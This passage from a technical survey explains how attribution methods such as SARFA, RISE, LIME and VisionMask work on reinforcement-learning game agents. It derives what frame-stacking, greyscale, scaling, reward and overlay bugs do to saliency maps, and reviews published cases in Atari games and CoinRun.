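(Huber and colleagues print $K$ as the divergence itself, which would reward what the original formula penalises.)

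If the numbers in the earlier example are action values, the chosen action's share falls from 0.731 to 0.525, so $\Delta p$ is 0.206. There is only one other action, so the distribution over the remaining actions cannot change. $K$ is therefore 1, and the score is 0.342. Raising both values by 0.45 gives a score of zero, as it should.

The penalty for reshuffling is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 2 and the other two actions each have a value of 1, and a perturbation changes only those two, to 1.9 and 0.1. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.089, $K$ is 0.78, and the score is 0.160, compared with 0.164 without any penalty. The harmonic mean stays close to $2\Delta p$ when $\Delta p$ is much smaller than $K$, so the penalty matters mainly for perturbations that have a large effect on the chosen action.

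The softmax also makes the scores depend on the scale of the rewards. Two action values 0.04 apart, the average gap in Seaquest, get shares of 51% and 49%. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would change these shares to 98% and 2% without changing which action is best. SARFA scores are therefore comparable within one map, but hardly comparable between agents trained with different reward scales.

### Random and learned masks

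Altering one area at a time can miss areas that matter. If $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both pixels are 1, covering either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, even though covering both would change the output.

RISE, another method that Huber and colleagues tested, covers many areas at once and at random. It multiplies the observation by $N$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, each of which keeps any given part with probability $p$, and scores a pixel $\lambda$ by

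$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{m=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_m)\, M_m(\lambda)$

A pixel's RISE score is roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible. In the example with the maximum and $p = 0.5$, both pixels score 1. A third pixel with no influence would still score 0.75, because the output is usually high whether or not that pixel is visible, so only differences between RISE scores are informative.

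LIME, a related method, divides the frame into patches of similar colour, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model's weights are the patches' scores. RISE and LIME both need many passes through the network. On Huber and colleagues' single graphics card, RISE took about 5 seconds per map with 3,000 masks, and LIME took up to 34 seconds in its slowest configuration. Occlusion took 11 seconds with one-pixel patches and under 3 seconds with two-by-two-pixel patches.

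VisionMask replaces random masks with learned ones. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, train a second network, the explainer, to produce a mask $m_i$ for every action $i$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The explainer's masks split the observation $s$ into two images:

$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$

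The first keeps what the mask selects, the second keeps the rest, and $r$ fills the gaps. (The game's background worked best as filler.) The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then processes both images. Let $z_{ij}$ be its logit for action $j$ when it receives $s_i$, and $a$ the action it chose for the full observation. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the training loss is

$L_a = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}} - \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$

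The first term is small if the image selected for action $a$ leads the agent to choose $a$ over the other actions. The second is small if this image supports $a$ more than the images selected for other actions do. Another part of the loss pushes the agent's action probabilities for the leftover images towards equality, so that nothing useful remains outside the mask. A third part keeps the average mask value close to a set limit, since otherwise a mask covering the whole frame would satisfy the other two parts.

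Training the explainer requires gradients through the agent, but afterwards it produces its masks quickly, in one pass from the observation alone. The masks also take combinations of pixels into account. Zuo and colleagues consider the failure to do this the main weakness of methods that alter one area at a time. However, a VisionMask map is another network's prediction about the agent. If someone retrains the agent or corrects a wrapper, the explainer keeps producing masks for the old agent until it is retrained too. The explainer also produces only one mask per action, with the frame's width and height, so the mask doesn't distinguish between stacked frames.

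### The methods compared

The table lists the computation needed to produce one map of one output. "Layers" means that the method needs access to the network's weights and internal values, and "outputs only" means that the developer only needs to be able to run the network on altered observations.

| Method | Question answered | Cost | Access needed | Per-frame detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast would the output change if this pixel changed slightly? | One forward and one backward pass | Layers | Yes |
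| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels feed the active units that raise the output? | One forward and one backward pass | Layers, with altered ReLUs | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the patterns that raise the output? | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Layers | No |
| Gradient times input | What does this pixel's value add, judging by the local slope? | One forward and one backward pass | Layers | Yes |
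| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline input belongs to this pixel? | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Layers | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What share of the output reaches this pixel? | One forward pass and one pass back | Layers, with a rule for each type | Yes |
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall without this patch? | One forward pass per patch | Outputs only | If each frame is covered separately |
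| Blur perturbation | How far do all the logits, or the critic's value, move when this area is blurred? | 256 forward passes for an 80 by 80 frame | Outputs only | If each frame is blurred separately |
| SARFA | Does altering this area weaken the chosen action relative to the others? | One forward pass per area | Outputs only | If each frame is altered separately |
| RISE | How high is the output on average when this pixel is visible? | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes | Outputs only | If each frame has its own masks |
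| LIME | What weight does this patch have in a linear imitation of the network? | A thousand or more forward passes and a model fit | Outputs only | If each frame has its own patches |
| VisionMask | Which part of the frame is enough to produce this action? | Training once, then one pass of the explainer | Gradients through the agent during training | No |

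## What each kind of bug does to a map

The same bug outside the network can leave one kind of map blank and another unchanged, because the methods measure different things. Researchers have published observations of only a few of these effects. A developer has to derive the rest from the methods' formulas, usually for a single unit of the network and with made-up numbers. Effects described here without a named source are derived this way. Real networks combine thousands of units, so the derivations are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

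### Identical frames

Rosynski and colleagues report finding a stacking bug with attribution maps, but they don't describe how it looked. For one common stacking bug, the arithmetic of training gives the answer. Suppose a wrapper stores four references to one array, so that the four frames of every observation are identical throughout training. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

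$z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_i w_{k,i}\,x_{k,i}$

Here $k$ numbers the frames, $i$ numbers the pixels that the unit covers, and $b$ is a constant. Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss $L$, the error that training tries to reduce:

$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{k,i}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_{k,i}$

When the frames are identical, $x_{k,i}$ is the same for every $k$, so the four weights for one pixel receive identical updates. The differences between them therefore keep their random initial values. This also holds for optimisers that adjust each weight's step size to its past gradients, since those are the same for all four weights.

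For example, suppose the four weights start at 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.00, and training adds 0.10 to each. They end at 0.12, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.10, so the frames account for 27%, 20%, 30% and 23% of the unit's gradient at that pixel. The four maps therefore look much alike, with the same sign and highlights in the same places. Blurring one frame at a time exaggerates the differences because the blur score squares the change in output. The shares become 29%, 16%, 34% and 20%. In a barely trained network, the shares can be very uneven despite the bug. If training had added only 0.01 to each weight, they would be 37.5%, 0%, 50% and 12.5%.

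Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, proved a general theorem that covers this case. If a certain kind of change to the weights never affects the loss, training in very small steps conserves a corresponding combination of weights. Here, raising one frame's weight and lowering another's by the same amount never affects the loss, and the conserved combination is the difference between the two. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, breaks the rule. The difference then falls as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ the training time, and the four shares drift towards 25% each. (Kunin and colleagues derived this formula for sums of weights and confirmed it on a large image classifier. The same steps give it for differences.)

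When the frames are identical, the unit's output depends only on the sum of the four weights, so it also can't detect motion. In a healthy network, a unit that compares two frames has weights of opposite sign, so its gradient map is positive in one frame and negative in the next at the same place. Rosynski and colleagues saw something similar in a Breakout agent trained with a variant of DQN. Under guided backpropagation, the newest frame had the most positive scores and the oldest the most negative. In the maps for the older frames, the scores were positive at the ball's old position and negative around its current one. If these scores were true derivatives, the output would rise if the ball had been at the old position and not at the current one, as expected of a network that uses motion. But in the other agents, the negative scores surrounded the objects and did not depend on the frame.

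Healthy networks usually give the newest frame the most weight. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared the average size of the first-layer weights for each of the four frames. In agents trained with gradients, the weights for the newest frame were the largest. No frame stood out in agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to the weights instead of calculating gradients, or in randomly drawn filters. Nearly equal weights are therefore suspicious in a gradient-trained agent, but they can have causes other than a bug. The balance varied between games, and the DQN agents with relatively large weights on past frames were often playing games that other researchers had identified as needing memory. When an agent had failed to learn, as DQN often did in Venture, its filters looked random.

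Maps that highlight different objects in different frames are better evidence that the frame stack works. *The Game Imitation* (2017) drew a separate map for each of four stacked frames in a network trained to imitate play in a game with Mario and Pikachu. In one situation, the maps for the more recent frames highlighted Pikachu, while those for the older frames highlighted mainly Mario. If the four frames had been identical, the maps could have differed this way only because of leftover differences in the initial weights.

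If the stacked frames were identical, Grad-CAM maps would not show the trail of earlier ball positions that Rosynski and colleagues saw in Breakout, because the frames would contain only one ball position.

If the frames are identical only during evaluation, the network has the same weights as a healthy one, and the two frames still get opposite signs. For example, a detector $y = 3(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$ that receives a ball pixel of 0.8 in both frames outputs 0. Gradient times input assigns that pixel +2.4 in the new frame and −2.4 in the old one. Blurring both frames together leaves the output at 0, so the blur-based saliency score is zero.

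A developer can check whether the stacked frames are identical by subtracting them from one another, but should do this mid-episode while something is moving. Gymnasium's frame-stacking wrapper fills the stack with copies of the first observation after a reset, so identical frames are correct at that point.

### Reversed and scrambled frames

Reversing the order of the frames in both training and evaluation doesn't harm learning and only makes the map's frame numbers look wrong. The frame labelled "oldest" would usually have the largest scores. The same would happen if a library deliberately put the newest frame first and the plotting code was written for the opposite order.

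A reversal only in evaluation does harm the agent, but it leaves some maps unchanged. Suppose the ball has just arrived at the pixel, so that $x_{\text{new}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{old}} = 0$. The same motion detector outputs 3. The reversal swaps the two values, and the output becomes −3, as if the ball had just left.

| Method | Correct order (new, old) | Reversed in evaluation (new, old) |
|---|---|---|
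| Plain gradient | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Blur, each frame separately | 4.5, 0 | 0, 4.5 |
| Blur, both frames together | 4.5 | 4.5 |

(The blur rows assume that the blur removes the ball completely, and they apply the half-squared change to this one output.)

In a real network, the gradient map does change, because a ReLU after this unit would pass on the 3 but block the −3, and units with the opposite weights would become active instead. The result resembles an ordinary map for a ball travelling the other way, with no visible sign of the bug. A better check is to write a step counter into one corner of each raw frame and read the four numbers in the array that reaches the network.

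A reshape used in place of a transpose is easier to recognise. With rows and columns counted from zero, the pixel at row 50, column 40 of the newest frame moves to row 33, column 79 of the third supposed frame, with the same pixel from the three older frames just to its left. Objects in the top quarter of the picture can receive attribution only in the first supposed frame. The maps look like noise when laid over the properly ordered frames, but the scrambling is obvious when they are laid over the actual array.

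### An object missing from the observation

The OpenAI case of the missing fish in Seaquest shows that a wrong greyscale weight can remove an object. To find out what a map would show, take illustrative colours of (0, 60, 150) for the water and (30, 160, 30) for a fish. If $g$ is the weight of green and the other weights are correct, the fish's contrast with the water is

$0.299 \times 30 + g \times 100 - 0.114 \times 120 = 100g - 4.71$

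The standard weight of 0.587 gives a contrast of 54 grey levels out of 255. With a weight of 0.047, chosen only as an example, the water and the fish both become grey level 20, so there is no contrast between them.

Blurring the fish now changes nothing if no other object is within reach of the blur, so the score is exactly zero. The plain gradient there can still be large, because it measures how much the output would change if those pixels changed. But it doesn't show the outline of a fish, because the network receives the same numbers there as in empty water.

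Contribution methods fall between the two. With a black baseline, the missing fish's pixels can receive a score because the water's value after scaling is 20/255, or 0.078, rather than zero. With a baseline of the water's grey, they score zero. Covering those pixels with a black square can also give a score, because the square is darker than the water. The blur and the background-grey baseline are therefore safer for an object that may be missing.

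An object can also become faint without disappearing. With a green weight of 0.147, the contrast is 10 instead of 54. For a linear network with the same weights, the blur score falls with the square of the contrast, to about 3% of its former value. On a normal colour scale, the fish looks ignored, although the network responds to it. A network trained on faint fish might learn larger weights that partly compensate for the lower contrast.

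In many cases, an agent also ignores an object that is plainly visible. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They attribute this to the game's determinism, which let the agent win by executing a precise series of actions. After the agent hit its winning shot, the map centred on the ball. This was a blur map, so the later highlight is also evidence that the ball had reached the network.

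In Seaquest, two of Rosynski and colleagues' agents had learned to stay at one depth and shoot left or right. Fish at that depth had strong gradients, and fish elsewhere had almost none. A colour error should have made fish of the same colour vanish from the map at every depth, as long as the background was the same.

It is easy to make up a plausible story about why a saliency map doesn't highlight an object. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. According to Beylier and colleagues, who cite that survey, experiments had verified only 7% of such claims. A quick first check is to compare the values of the object's pixels in the observation with those of the background. If the object is there, a counterfactual test, such as moving it in the game,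 can show whether the agent responds to it.

### The overlay error

If a developer draws the Seaquest map on the array that reached the network, it shows empty water with no highlights. The fish are missing from the input, which points to a bug in the preprocessing. If the developer draws the same map over the raw colour screen instead, the fish are clearly visible but not highlighted. The developer would then naturally conclude that the agent ignores fish and look for a problem in training.

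Published maps are often drawn over the raw screen. Greydanus and colleagues enlarged their maps to the size of the Atari frames and added them to one of the colour channels. Rosynski and colleagues laid the original game frames over the gradients at 50% opacity, so that gradients were easier to match with objects. This is a sensible way to explain an agent whose preprocessing is known to be correct, but it hides preprocessing errors, which a developer may be looking for.

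The error can also occur when scores are reported as numbers instead of drawn as a map. Beylier and colleagues add up scores over the pixels of labelled objects. If someone took the labels from the raw screen, a fish missing from the observation would still have a labelled area, and most gradient and contribution methods would give that area a score. A bar chart could then show 4% of the agent's relevance going to the missing fish.

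Cropping can also shift the highlights. Suppose a wrapper shrinks the screen from 210 to 110 rows, then removes 18 rows at the top and 8 at the bottom. If the plotting code stretches the remaining 84 rows over the whole screen, the top edge of the map lands 34 screen rows too high and the bottom edge 15 rows too low, so highlights appear beside the objects they belong to.

A similar mismatch can occur when the map and the displayed frame come from different times. In one picture, Rosynski and colleagues project the map for a frame nine steps back onto the current frame, so a highlight on a moving fish would appear where the fish used to be. In games with blinking objects, a highlight can fall on an empty part of the latest raw screen, because taking the maximum over two frames preserves an object that the latest screen doesn't show.

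The remedy is to enlarge the observation, draw each map over its own frame, and keep the raw screen beside it for identifying objects. A difference between the observation and the raw screen may indicate a bug, even before anyone interprets the scores.

### Cropped edges

When a wrapper crops rows from the observation, those rows have no scores, so a correctly drawn map ends where the observation ends. An object that moves into the cropped area disappears from both the observation and the map. A map placed correctly over the raw screen leaves a blank strip at the edge where the rows were removed.

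Some networks produce a blank or faint strip even when the image is complete. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that missed clearly visible lights in one horizontal band of the image. In one scene, its score for one of these lights was 7%, but shifting the picture up or down made the light detectable. The cause was padding, the border of zeros that many convolutional layers add around their input. At some image sizes, the layers use this border on one side only, which makes the filters lopsided.

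Alsallakh and colleagues also counted the paths from each pixel to the last convolutional layer. The same count for the standard Atari network, which has no padding, gives 144 paths for a pixel in the centre of an 84 by 84 image, 12 for one in the middle of an edge, and 1 for a corner pixel. Faint edges in a map are therefore normal, though later layers can give the edge positions larger weights.

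For a layer without padding, with filter width $k$ and step $s$, the filters fit the input exactly if

$h_{\text{in}} = s(h_{\text{out}} - 1) + k$

At 84 pixels, all three layers of the Atari network satisfy this: $84 = 4 \times 19 + 8$, $20 = 2 \times 8 + 4$ and $9 = 1 \times 6 + 3$. At 80 pixels, the first layer fits and produces 19 positions, but the second layer uses only 18 of them. The last four rows and columns of the image have no path to the output, so their gradient is exactly zero whatever the network has learned. A developer could easily mistake the blank strip on the map for a cropping bug. Comparing the edges of the observation with the raw screen shows whether the pixels are missing or the network isn't using them.

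### Wrong scaling

If the evaluation code divides the pixels by 255 twice, a network trained on correctly scaled images receives values 255 times too small. For a linear unit, the gradient doesn't change, contributions measured from black shrink by a factor of 255, and blur scores shrink by a factor of 255², or 65,025. In a network with ReLUs, the input is so close to black that the constants $b$ determine which units are active. The gradient map then hardly changes during the game, which is probably the easiest sign to notice.

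If the error is also present in training, its effect on the gradient map can reverse. The first-layer weights would have to be 255 times larger to compute the same function from inputs 255 times smaller, which would make the gradient map 255 times stronger and leave the contributions unchanged. Training may never produce weights that large, because they start small.

Many plotting programs hide these effects by scaling each map to its own maximum. Rosynski and colleagues compared this with using one scale for a whole video. The single scale made the highlights flash less and the transitions smoother, and it let viewers recognise less familiar states by their weaker gradients. To find scaling bugs, a developer also needs the unscaled numbers from both training and evaluation.

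A faint map alone is weak evidence of a scaling bug. In an actor-critic agent that Rosynski and colleagues trained on Breakout, the actor's gradients were visible only after being multiplied by 250. Incorrect pixel scaling is an unlikely cause, even though 250 is close to the usual scaling factor of 255, because the critic's gradients were visible without multiplication and both outputs depend on the same observation. If the gradients were of action probabilities, they would also be faint when the agent was almost certain which action to choose. Printing the smallest and largest values in the observation array is a quicker test for a scaling bug than any map.

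### Information leaked into the frame

A frame can contain information that lets the agent do well without learning the intended task. In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues drew hints about the right action into the frame. A map should highlight such leaked information, but it may still highlight the objects the agent was meant to use.

Suppose a leaked pixel $x_1$ always has the same value as a useful feature $x_2$, and the correct output equals that value. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates, as with identical frames, and both end at 0.5. The useful feature keeps half of its score, so the map still looks reasonable. If the leak disappears in evaluation, the output is half of what it should be.

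*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar ambiguity in linear controllers. With a single training level, the controller can give a share $\alpha$ of the weight to features that generalise and $1 - \alpha$ to features specific to that level, and any $\alpha$ works equally well in training.

Song and colleagues also give an example from a real game, Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earned reward for moving right. The map highlighted the timer, the scoreboard and background objects such as clouds, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1052 to 1141 with one network and from 1130 to 1250 with another, where the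 standard deviation between runs was 40. These experiments, rather than the map, show that the scoreboard was sufficient for training and harmed generalisation.

A highlighted score display is often harmless. Beylier and colleagues found that in both Breakout and a custom version of Pong, the displayed score had high relevance early in training, before the relevance moved to the ball and other objects. In Breakout, changing the score display did not measurably affect the performance of any of the four algorithms they tested. Changing the colour of the bricks almost completely ruined two DQN-type agents, whose maps had about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, but did not affect the two algorithms with about 20% there.

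The network may also not use the leak. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained to predict the reward from Atari frames. In Breakout, the network's blur map mostly highlighted the ball, even though it could have predicted the reward from the score display. The paper still recommends removing the score display when testing methods that learn rewards.

A frame stack that isn't emptied at a reset leaks frames from the previous game into the first three observations of the next. Highlights on those frames mark objects that no longer exist, so a developer has to draw the maps for these observations separately.

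### A wrong reward

A reward bug leaves the observation intact and changes which objects are worth responding to. Beylier and colleagues came close to a controlled test of this with two versions of a custom Pong that had the same two balls. In the first version, only the first ball earned reward. In the second, the agent also earned reward for hitting the second ball. Agents trained on the first version gave more relevance to the first ball, and agents trained on the second version gave more to the second. The profiles of 50 agents per version were almost completely separate, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 means full separation.

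If a wrapper rewards the wrong event, the map should therefore clearly highlight the wrong object. But a highlighted object doesn't necessarily affect the reward. The second ball still had some relevance for the agents that earned nothing from it, and they went after it in some trials.

A missing penalty can instead leave an important object unlit. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents' maps didn't highlight the ghosts, so they examined the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. That is how the game's score works, so it wasn't a bug, but a wrapper that dropped a penalty would produce the same map. The object would be present in the observation but unlit in both the actor's and the critic's maps. When a known event occurs, printing the raw reward beside the reward that reaches the training code distinguishes the two cases.

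### Signs and checks

The table lists the expected signs, most of which are derived. "Contribution" covers gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, with a black baseline where the method needs one.

| Bug | Sign by method | Innocent explanation | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical frames throughout training | Gradient and contribution: four similar maps with highlights in the same places. Blur per frame: similar scores. Grad-CAM: no trail | Start of an episode, a motionless scene or an untrained network | Subtract the frames from one another while something is moving |
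| Identical frames in evaluation only | Gradient: opposite signs may remain. Contribution: scores cancel between frames. Blur of all frames: no score from motion detectors | Start of an episode or a motionless scene | Same subtraction, in the evaluation program |
| Frames reversed in training and evaluation | All per-frame methods: largest scores usually in the frame labelled oldest | A library that puts the newest frame first, or a game that needs memory | Write a step counter into each raw frame |
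| Frames reversed in evaluation only | Gradient: unchanged for a linear unit. Contribution: scores change frame and sign. Blur of all frames: unchanged for a linear unit | An object that really is moving the other way | Compare step counters in training and evaluation |
| Frames scrambled by a reshape | All per-frame methods: noise over the correct frames, stripes over the actual array | A noisy gradient map | Display the array that reaches the network |
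| Object lost in greyscale conversion | Gradient: possibly strong, but without an outline. Contribution: possibly non-zero. Blur: zero | The agent ignores a visible object | Compare the object's pixels with the background, then move the object |
| Edge cropped away | All methods: no scores for the missing rows | Unused score area, or a network that makes little use of border pixels | Place an object at the edge and look for it in the observation |
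| Pixels scaled down twice in evaluation | Gradient: nearly the same map for every observation. Contribution: very faint. Blur: fainter still | An almost certain policy, or a plotting scale set by another map | Print the array's smallest and largest values in both programs |
| Information leaked into the frame | All methods: a highlight on the leak, possibly alongside the intended objects | Early training, or a score display that has no effect on play | Cover the suspected area and measure the game score |
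| Wrong reward | All methods: an unexpected object lit, or an important visible object unlit | A leftover response to a distractor, or a game that really gives no penalty | Print raw and processed rewards at a known event |
| Map drawn on the wrong image | All methods: missing objects look ignored, or highlights lie beside objects | A blinking object that the latest raw screen doesn't show | Draw each map on its own frame of the observation |

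## Cases in which a map exposed a bug outside the network

Few researchers have reported finding a bug outside the network with an attribution map. The main examples date from 2018 to 2021, but several of them involve an error inside the network, a leak that the researchers had planted, or a game that worked as its makers intended. Developers could often have found the same problem without a map, by looking at the observation or printing the rewards.

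### Wrong frame stacking

Rosynski and colleagues apparently published the only report of a frame-stacking bug found with attribution maps. They trained four kinds of agent on Seaquest and two of them also on Breakout. One, which they call DDDQN, was a variant of DQN with separate value and advantage streams, and it received four stacked frames. Another added an attention mechanism and a recurrent layer, and scored highest of the four on Seaquest, with 9,521 points. The other two were actor-critic agents, one with three stacked frames and one with a recurrent layer. For each agent they drew maps with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and two variants of their own. One variant, G1Grad-CAM, is Grad-CAM computed with the altered ReLU rule of guided backpropagation.

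The bug appears only in the conclusions, in a parenthesis. Rosynski and colleagues remark that the mistake need not lie in the network, and add that during the work they could see wrong stacking of the frames in a visualisation and correct it. (Their wording has the DDDQN agent making the correction, which presumably means that the error was in that agent's code.)

The paper doesn't mention the bug when describing its experiments. The appendix has 77 pictures, but no caption refers to a stacking error. Only four pictures map an older frame, and the three from the DDDQN agent in Breakout appear to show a working stack. It is therefore unknown whether the faulty stack contained duplicated, reversed or outdated frames, which game the agent was playing, which method revealed the error, and whether the repair raised the score.

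The sentences around the parenthesis are about Grad-CAM and G1Grad-CAM, so one of these may have been the method used. That would fit the Breakout results, where G1Grad-CAM clearly showed a trail of earlier ball and paddle positions. A stack of identical frames can't produce such a trail. But guided backpropagation, applied to each frame, could also have exposed a stacking error. Subtracting the frames from one another or adding a step counter would have been a quicker way to find it. The map may still have been useful because it gave the researchers a reason to check the stack.

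### Errors inside the network

Rosynski and colleagues give more detail about errors in the network itself. During development, their agent with the attention mechanism scored between 3,000 and 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as the standard design it was based on, so the score did not suggest a mistake. They then drew separate guided backpropagation maps for the value and advantage streams and saw that the network was learning only in the advantage stream. The gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic. They found two programming errors in the value stream. One layer had the wrong connections, and the code merged the two streams incorrectly. The finished agent later scored far higher, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from these repairs.

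In another case, an actor-critic agent with bidirectional recurrent layers failed to learn, and its maps were blank. The researchers also printed the output gradients, which were zero, so the printout revealed the same problem as the maps. They then calculated maps from each layer back to the input and found that only the first three layers were learning. When they replaced the bidirectional layers with ordinary recurrent ones, the higher layers began to learn too.

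The observation was correct here, so inspecting it could not have helped as the maps did. A map drawn from one stream or one layer narrows down where a network error lies. It has less of an advantage for a bug in a wrapper, because anyone can print the faulty array.

### Signs of learning after 325 episodes

Rosynski and colleagues also claim that maps can show much earlier than rewards whether an agent is learning. They saved their attention agent after 325 episodes of Seaquest, or about 250,000 steps, three quarters of which were random exploration. The G1Grad-CAM map already highlighted the fish and the submarine. The rewards didn't show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 episodes, so the researchers say maps can show it up to five times earlier. This could save a lot of time, as the rewards took two days to start rising.

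The evidence for this claim is weak. It comes from one agent saved at one moment, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye, with no untrained network for comparison. G1Grad-CAM also showed no visible highlights in the video of the same agent after full training, so a developer who got a blank map from this method couldn't tell whether the agent had learned nothing or a great deal.

The time saved matters less for bugs outside the network. A highlight on a fish after 325 episodes confirms that the fish appears in the network's input, but the developer could have confirmed that by displaying one observation before training.

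### Hint pixels planted in the frame

When researchers plant a bug themselves, they know in advance what a map should show. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame and lit only the pixel for the action that a strong, previously trained agent ranked highest. They then trained new agents to predict this expert's actions, without using rewards. The agents they called overfit could do well by using the hints alone. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the other objects in the game.

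Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents averaged scores at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tested.

The hint pixels were visible in every frame, including the control agents' frames, where they did no harm. Anyone who looked at the observation would have noticed this possible leak, but the map also gives evidence of whether the agent uses it. A developer could get the same evidence without a map by scrambling the pixels during play and checking whether the score drops.

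The experiment was an easy test for the maps because the researchers knew where to look and had put the leak in a part of the frame away from the objects. Even so, the overfit agents' maps highlighted both the hint pixels and the ball in some frames. Greydanus and colleagues don't quantify the difference between the two groups, so it is hard to judge how faint a leak the method could detect.

### The student survey

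Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether people with no experience of these agents could spot the leak. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each viewing, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy. The following numbers of students correspond to the percentages in the paper.

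| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Seven more students chose the correct answer after seeing the maps. The strength of this evidence depends on how many students switched in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 64 surveys. If twelve switched to it and five switched away, it would occur about once in seven. Every student also saw the plain videos first, so some might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the maps.

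The students also answered a question about what visual information each agent mainly used. Without the maps, 67.7% of them named the ball for the overfit agent. With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. The answers changed more than on the robustness question, but this question is also easier because the map highlights the answer directly. To judge robustness, a student also has to realise that an agent which depends on the pixels would fail without them. On that question, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent even after seeing the maps.

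### Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

Greydanus and colleagues also drew maps for agents that played badly. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents never surpassed the human baseline. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors, whose appearance changes as the player eats the dots, instead of the player's own position. The maps highlighted neither the player nor the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that the agents received zero reward, rather than a penalty, for being caught.

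This zero follows from the game's scoring. It would be a bug only if the developer had meant to add a penalty, and nothing in the paper suggests that. Being caught still means fewer points later, because the agent loses a life. But Greydanus and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 decisions away for less than 1%. An agent with lives to spare may therefore learn little from losing one. Ending the training episode at each lost life would make the loss more immediate, though Machado and colleagues recommend against it.

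Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are bad. They did not add a penalty and retrain the agent, so this explanation remains untested. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between ice floes, the agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next floe. In the racing game Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. Both maps failed to highlight an important object, as in Ms. Pac-Man, but the researchers reported nothing unusual about the reward in either game. A missing highlight is therefore a reason to print the rewards, but only weak evidence that they will look unusual.

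### Hidden obstacles in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs to the right, past saws, enemies and chasms, to reach a coin. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton used attribution to study an agent that failed about one level in 200. They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer rather than to the pixels, and grouped the scores by the type of object the layer detected. The maps showed which objects raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success.

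Some of the failures came from information missing from the observation. In one level, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and by the time the saw came back into view, the agent could not avoid it. In another level, the platform the agent was going to land on moved below the bottom of the picture. The agent received a single frame and had no memory, so it could not use what it had seen a moment earlier.

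This was a limitation of the design rather than a bug. Hilton's team chose a network without memory so that they wouldn't have to display several frames at once. A frame stack might have helped with the hidden saw if an older frame still showed it. The map was useful for following the agent's estimates from step to step, although the video alone would have shown the enemy covering the saw. The team picked these examples by hand and noted that an unlucky random choice of action was often part of the cause.

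The researchers tested their interpretation of the maps by editing the network. They removed the hidden-layer pattern that the maps associated with saws and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures caused by enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%, so the pattern did help the agent avoid saws. When the researchers instead made saws invisible to the original agent, failures caused by saws rose to 32.20%, so the agent must also have had other ways to detect them.

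The test with invisible saws also measures what a bug outside the network can do, because it reproduces the effect of preprocessing that erases an object only during evaluation. The agent still completed about two thirds of the levels. A developer who saw only this success rate might have blamed poor generalisation.

### The missing velocity squares

A real mismatch between training and evaluation arose when other researchers reused this agent. An agent has to know its velocity to play CoinRun well, but a single ordinary frame doesn't show it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, lists frame stacking and a recurrent network as possible solutions. The developers instead painted two small squares into the upper left corner of each frame, which led to the fastest learning. The shade of one square encodes horizontal velocity, from black for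 full speed left to white for full speed right. The other encodes vertical velocity, with black for down and white for up.

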